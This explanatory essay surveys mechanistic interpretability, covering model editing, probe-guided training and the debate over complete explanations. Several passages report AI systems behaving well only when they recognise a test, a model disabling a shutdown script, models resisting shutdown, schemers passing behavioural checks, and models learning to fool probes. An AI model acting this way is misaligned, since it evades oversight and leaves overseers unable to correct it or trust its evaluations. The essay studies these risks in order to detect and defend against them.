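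Researchers can use an explanation in terms of meaning to predict an edit's side effects on inputs that nobody has collected. Barez imagines a component that seems to detect a patient's age but actually detects risk factors in general. Deleting it to reduce age bias would also remove legitimate judgements about risk. Researchers could discover this before editing by testing the component on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few.

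Barez's agenda, published at Oxford in January 2026, makes such predictions a regular part of editing. In its main example, a doctor objects that a model gives too much weight to age when it advises against surgery. An AI agent would propose several edits, from suppressing a few neurons to fine-tuning, and estimate what each would fix and what else it would change. It would then choose one and show it to the doctor for approval, along with the predicted outcomes. The agent would compare the edits by running each one on held-out examples. These tests can catch side effects before the edited model is used, but they measure the effects on a sample rather than deriving them from an explanation.

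A partial explanation can be used to predict how an edit will affect behaviours known to rely on the edited component. Predicting that the edit will have no other effects requires knowing everything the component does and how later layers respond when it changes.

### New inputs and further training

An edit also has to work outside the data used to design it. COAR's deletion of the fence class also worked on drawings and on another altered version of the image collection. In their fifth task, Shah and colleagues edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can mistake a household object for a taxi if someone adds the word "taxi" to the picture. They chose the edit using text added by computer, and accuracy rose from 51% to 89% on such images and from 54% to 86% on photos with real written labels.

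The Qwen edit seems to depend more on the test conditions. Goworek and colleagues cite a critic who found that its gain in mathematics shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, the rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. But IT之家 reports that the edited model's score on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%.

A partial explanation can meet this requirement if the new inputs use the same mechanism. It can also suggest which inputs to test. For example, the explanation of the bracket circuit predicted mistakes on long lists. But GPT-2 small used connections outside the published circuit when sentences repeated both names, and an edit designed around that circuit could have missed those connections.

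Further training poses a different challenge because it can change the mechanism itself. SHIFT passed a mild test of this, in which agreement with gender fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%, even though the retraining data still rewarded using gender. But the retraining started from a classifier with 55 features switched off, so the result doesn't show what would happen if training could restore them.

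Barez expects edits that remove components to last longer than the effects of training a model not to show a behaviour, because no prompt can restore a computation whose parts are gone. The agenda rates the robustness of such edits as high, but this is still an expectation, which it proposes to test with adversarial prompts and by counting the training examples needed to bring the behaviour back. The argument about prompts also assumes that the edit removed every route to the behaviour. Even a complete explanation of the forward pass would not guarantee that an edit lasts, because fine-tuning can build a new route that the explanation doesn't cover.

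### Choosing what training teaches

Because training can undo an edit, researchers may do better to influence what the model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this intentional design. In its example, training a model on many texts that solve simple mathematics problems in pirate language makes it better at mathematics, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants the model to learn only the mathematics from such texts.

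To see what a text would teach, Goodfire compares autoencoder features with the gradient that training uses to adjust the model. For a text with T tokens, feature i gets the score

s_i = (1/T) Σ_t f_i,t (v_i · g_t)

where f_i,t is the feature's activation at token t, v_i its direction and g_t the gradient of the residual stream there. On the pirate text, high-scoring features include pirate language and mathematics, but also encouraging phrases and sentences that begin with "So". A person, or a language model with written principles, could then decide which of these changes to accept.

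Goodfire warns that the obvious way to reject a change, removing its direction from the gradient, eventually fails because it works against gradient descent. Training on the texts still rewards pirate language, so the model learns another way to represent it. If two directions can both produce the word "matey", blocking one still lets training strengthen the other. This is the same problem as a backup route, except that training creates the route after the edit.

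Goodfire's most concrete alternative comes from its work on reducing hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as true. A probe detects signs of hallucination in a model's activations, and training rewards answers that show fewer of these signs. If the probe read the activations of the model being trained, that model could learn to change them while still hallucinating. Goodfire therefore runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model that reads the answers, so the model being trained can improve its score only by changing what it writes. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. These are the company's own claims about its product area, and a model could still learn to write false answers that the probe fails to detect.

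Intentional design can be useful without a complete explanation. Goodfire considers broad traits such as helpfulness, verbosity and caution fairly easy to detect and shape with current tools. Its techniques can also rewire small circuits, but specifying complicated computations remains a long-term goal. One obstacle is that a model's components can change meaning during training, which makes their labels out of date.

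Barez's agenda proposes a riskier way to edit the weights. It uses an "investigator", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. If a doctor says that hair colour should not affect a recommendation, the system would adjust the medical model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters. It would then check the correction by asking the investigator again on test cases. This resembles the training against a probe that Goodfire warns about, because the medical model could learn to produce activations that mislead the investigator. Checking with the same investigator might not reveal this.

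Goodfire suggests using some interpretability techniques for training and others for testing. Barez also plans tests that don't depend on the investigator's answers, including checks of the model's behaviour and experiments with planted backdoors whose triggers researchers already know. These would be better evidence than a successful repair alone. Hase and colleagues found that ROME could change facts in layers where causal tracing had found little sign of them, which casts doubt on the agenda's argument that an edit that fixes a problem must have targeted the right place.

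## Whether completeness is the right goal

Most edits and safety checks don't need a guarantee about the whole network, so researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete explanation. Some expect full understanding to help where nothing else will. Others have abandoned that goal for narrower tasks, or think no usable explanation of a large model exists.

### The case for full understanding

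Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of a complete explanation in December 2025, speaking only for himself. His first reason is that observing a model's behaviour often isn't enough to tell which of two hypotheses about it is correct. A model that is scheming, which means hiding its real aims from its developers, could pass the same tests as an honest one. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a few bits of information, whereas a debugger shows the program's state and exposes wrong assumptions that the programmer never thought to check.

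The second reason is that future systems may differ a lot from present ones. Developers can better judge which changes would break a safety method if they know why it works, not just that it has worked so far. Without that knowledge, they may discover too late that a change has broken it.

Gao also answers the complaint that nobody can measure progress towards such a vague goal. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so researchers can use weaker tests and tighten them as the methods improve. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible. His nearer target is an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Building one might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

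In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traces many of AI's risks to the fact that nobody can see how the models work. Developers can't rule out harmful behaviour whose mechanism they don't know, and they discover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) only by trying them. Lenders can't use such models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. He bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He worried that extremely capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

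This goal is more modest than Gao's, because a scan that finds most problems doesn't have to explain the whole forward pass. Amodei writes that interpretability is not all or nothing, but he expected to reach this goal by mapping features and circuits at very large scale. By his figures, Anthropic had found 30 million features in a mid-sized model that may contain a billion or more concepts, so it had found perhaps 3% or less of them.

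### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once aimed mainly to reverse-engineer networks completely. By 2025, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of this goal was probably dead. That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the team had dropped that goal. Learned features still left large errors that showed no sign of going away. Networks compensated for ablations, which made the results hard to interpret, and models designed to be interpretable looked too expensive for frontier use. Meanwhile, the behaviour that mattered had moved to long chains of reasoning and tool use, where a single forward pass is a small part of the process.

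The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and looks for a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in a current model. It then tries the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between their activations as a steering vector v. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the activations h during the tests:

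h′ = h − αv

Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little about what was happening inside the model, and years of work on sparse autoencoders had produced nothing better for the purpose.

Gao could also cite this case to support his side. Only work on the model's internals revealed that the behavioural test had failed. The partial understanding also left open a question that Google DeepMind raises in a footnote. If the vector contained some concept related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doesn't believe this happened, but Gao wants a debugger to answer this kind of question.

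The team explained another case without needing access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so conflicting instructions do not explain the behaviour in every model.

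Critics think this approach discourages the research that produces real understanding. A commenter on the essay doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once researchers judge interpretability against simpler methods, only work that outperforms those methods survives, whether or not it explains anything. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but says too many already do. It also accepts proxy tasks that test understanding directly, such as discovering a goal that someone else has trained into a model.

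### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an experiment that had done much to change the team's mind. They tested whether features from sparse autoencoders would help a classifier recognize harmful intent in prompts, including prompts unlike those in its training data. They chose this practical task expecting the features to do well on it.

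The standard method is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the activations x at one place in the model. Its rival used only a small set S of k autoencoder features f:

linear probe: score = w · x + b

sparse probe: score = Σ w_i f_i + b, summed over the k features in S

The researchers reasoned that a probe with only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so should generalize better to new kinds of prompt. They used activations from layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. To make the test hard, they added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking for a word count of a dangerous-looking text.

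| | Training | Test on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), harmless prompts that look toxic, an internal chat collection |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a computer-generated suffix | Two jailbreak prompts absent from training |
| Harmless requests about a suspicious text | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms |
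| Prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. With around 20 features, the sparse probe fit the training data and handled other prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. This was the opposite of what they had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

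In a follow-up, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on the new kinds of prompt, or 0.039 with the retrained autoencoder. Some of the missing information was therefore in the part of the activations that the features failed to reproduce.

The features did help reveal accidental differences between the two training collections. A feature for question marks was among the best at separating them, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also uncover such problems. They also found that combining autoencoder probes with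 ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement over combining ordinary probes alone.

Smith and colleagues called their result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction, and they can't say why the features did worse than the linear probe. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly. The experiment is stronger evidence against one method of finding units than against complete explanation. It also weakens the assumption that a readable method will automatically be more robust. The task only required detecting harmful intent, which a linear probe can do without explaining how the model recognizes it.

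### Whether a short, true description exists

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject completeness as a goal in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They base their argument on complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts joined by weak, non-linear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Large networks are also complex systems, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think the networks' ability comes from that complexity.

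They then compare the terabytes of weights in an advanced model with an explanation that a person can keep in mind, which might be a paragraph of about a kilobyte, a billion times smaller. If a paragraph captured what the model does, someone could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, starting with the exceptions, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those are also the cases where a system is likely to do something dangerous.

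Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with past results in the field. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until the researchers looked at a second collection of text, where the pattern disappeared. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on one behaviour of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts it identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, with patterns of activity across many neurons that researchers can strengthen or suppress. In practice, this is close to the steering that Google DeepMind admires.

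*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists are not deterred by systems that are much harder to study. Complete access makes experiments easier, but it doesn't guarantee that a system has a short description. A file of random digits, for example, is also closed and deterministic, and it has no description shorter than itself.

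How short an explanation can be depends on how regular the network is as well as on its size, so the comparison of sizes proves less than it seems to. A short formula described most of what the modular addition network did, despite its many weights. A language model is surely regular in some respects, such as grammar or arithmetic, but it also stores a great many separate facts, and no formula will shorten a list of capital cities. An explanation can still be useful if it's too long to fit into a paragraph. Programmers can find and repair the relevant part of an operating system without being able to recite its source code. However, other programmers designed those parts to be separable, and training doesn't guarantee that a network's parts will be.

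ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated the value of the field in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, and the comments contain a sharper version of this disagreement. Lucius Bushnaq, who works on parameter decomposition, imagined a model that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty variables, such as furriness, size and length of tail, and its second half draws whatever they describe. An autoencoder trained on the second half would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" and, with a bigger dictionary, "fat giraffe". This list would be long and also misleading, because the second half never uses the concept of a giraffe. With the right fifty values it could draw a unicorn, even if it had never seen one. So a short and true description exists, and the method misses it.

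A commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that a language model has a vast number of tasks and performs roughly one at a time. Each task may have a short list of variables, but the combined list would be enormous. With 10,000 tasks of 50 variables each, it would have 500,000 entries, although any one text would need only 50. On this view both sides are partly right, since particular tasks have short explanations but the whole model has only a very long one. The neuron studies of late 2026 are consistent with this view, since single neurons had brief labels but explaining one prediction required a great many of them. A mathematician who replied to Gao raised a less comfortable possibility, that every small region of inputs might have a good explanation but these might never combine into an explanation of the whole model.

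### The last few per cent

If every usable explanation leaves something out, it matters what is left out. In *Take 1*, Steiner (2022) warned against relying on translating networks into detailed pseudocode because networks "leak", meaning that many parts are weakly connected to many others and these weak connections matter. Large flows of information account for most of what a network does, and successively smaller adjustments account for the rest. Steiner expected researchers to understand the obvious mechanisms and find the obvious faults, but not to be able to promise anything about the rest of the network.

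A commenter named beren answered that perhaps 20% of the circuits do 80% of the work, and that deception would need large-scale coordination across the network, so it should show up among those circuits. Steiner replied that this depends on what counts as work, because a lot of important thinking may go into reducing a language model's loss by the last 0.01 bits.

The 2023 debate put a number on this. One can measure how much of a model's performance an explanation recovers with

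recovered share = (L_base − L_expl) / (L_base − L_model)

where L_model is the model's loss, L_expl the loss when the explanation takes the model's place, and L_base the loss of a crude baseline that knows only how common words or word pairs are. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, estimated roughly that an explanation of GPT-4 with a share below 98% would predict text no better than GPT-3.5. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7 and the model a loss of 2. An explanation that recovers 98% has a loss of 7 − 0.98 × 5 = 2.1. If the previous model also had a loss of 2.1, the explanation might cover nothing that the new model had learned since. Greenblatt therefore wanted about 99% for large models.

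Existing explanations were far from complete, even for single parts of a model. Participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* said that replacing an induction head with a strict rule for continuing repeated text recovers about 10% to 20% of the head's effect. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a word's score when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered only 30% to 40%. Later explanations of whole models are also incomplete, including that of the four-layer model that Goodfire split into parameter components.

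Nanda found the 99% argument compelling but doubted that he needed to reach that figure. Some of the missing performance might come from the ablations, which put a model into unusual states. He also thought GPT-4 was better mainly in a few crucial places, not by 1% everywhere. For example, an average loss difference of 0.1 over 1,000 tokens could come entirely from 25 tokens with a difference of 4 each. In that case, researchers should test an explanation on those 25 tokens rather than on the average. The sceptics in the debate similarly suggested choosing a task that only the larger model can do and explaining 80% of its advantage, though they expected the attempt to fail.

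The average is an even worse guide to rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one token in a million, and the explanation's loss on that token is too high by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. An explanation could recover 99.9% and still miss the behaviour. A high recovered share therefore can't show that the remainder is harmless, though a low one can show that the explanation is poor. Nobody has shown whether dangerous behaviour would come from the large mechanisms, as beren expects, or from the small ones. In the autoencoder experiment, the missing part mattered most on unfamiliar prompts, which is a small reason for caution.

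### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Much of the disagreement shrinks once we ask what an explanation is for. A researcher can show that a model has a fault by finding one mechanism and good evidence for it, but a claim that the model has no faults covers everything in it. Amodei's blue teams had the easier task of finding a flaw that a red team had deliberately put into a model. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind praises an exercise of this kind but points out that the searchers also had training data containing suspicious documents, so part of their success came from searching text.

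Greenblatt doubted that even a perfect score would rule out scheming. Suppose researchers had translated the whole model into a huge program with sensible variables, each with the expected local effect. Scheming could still arise from how the parts interact, and nobody could read the entire program to exclude it. He thought such evidence was unlikely ever to lower his odds of scheming more than tenfold. For someone who started at 10%, that would leave about 1%, which is valuable but no guarantee. Testing a method on artificial schemers is also hard. Schemers built with simple training methods may be easier to detect than real ones, but builders who can use any technique can design schemers to defeat the method being tested.

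A reply to Gao makes the same objection to his goal. No person can hold all of a model's detail in mind. Unlimited time to answer a single question doesn't remove the difficulty, because being certain of the answer still requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. If a well-supported but uncertain answer is enough, his goal hardly differs from the pragmatic one.

John Wentworth, commenting on the 2023 debate, suggested an approach between these extremes, in which researchers look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some later part of the computation. Everything else can then affect that part only through those variables, so researchers can exclude many mechanisms without explaining them. Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, answered that circuit research already tries to do this but hasn't reached 99% with a small set, even for single behaviours.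 Google DeepMind would accept a limit on what the messy remainder can do instead of an explanation of it. The compact proofs for small networks set such limits, but the limits became loose very quickly.

Partial explanations therefore work well for finding faults and making many repairs, and the pragmatists have the better record on these tasks. Nothing yet replaces Gao's goal for providing assurances about the whole model, but Steiner suggests that developers could instead work out before training why a design should be safe, and use interpretability only to check the details on which that argument depends. Nanda, who was still working on reverse-engineering at the time, praised this suggestion in particular.

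Gao's claim that understanding will carry over to future systems is harder to judge. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that interpretability is not a good predictor of future systems. Google DeepMind expects the first dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models, and observes that much existing interpretability research hasn't transferred well.

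### What automated researchers would change

Most of these arguments assumed that people would do the explaining. At one minute per concept, a person working without a break would need about 1,900 years to label a billion concepts. At one cent per concept, an AI system would do it for 10 million dollars. Beren suggested in 2022 that automated tools could narrow down what people have to look at, and AI agents now describe neurons and sort features into groups. One supporter of Gao's position thinks a research programme should count as promising if it could succeed with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour, even if its present results look very limited.

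Automation lets researchers explain more of a network, but it doesn't shorten the explanation. If nobody can read the explanation, people will have to ask an AI system what it implies, and they will need a reason to trust the answers. This is less of a problem when a claim can be tested mechanically, because an ablation or an interchange intervention gives the same result whether a person or a model proposed the explanation. Automation should therefore help most where the tests are strict, but every current method fails Gao's strictest tests.

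Cammarata's essay of October 2026 renewed the optimistic case, but after Nanda's reply the two camps stood roughly where they had been.
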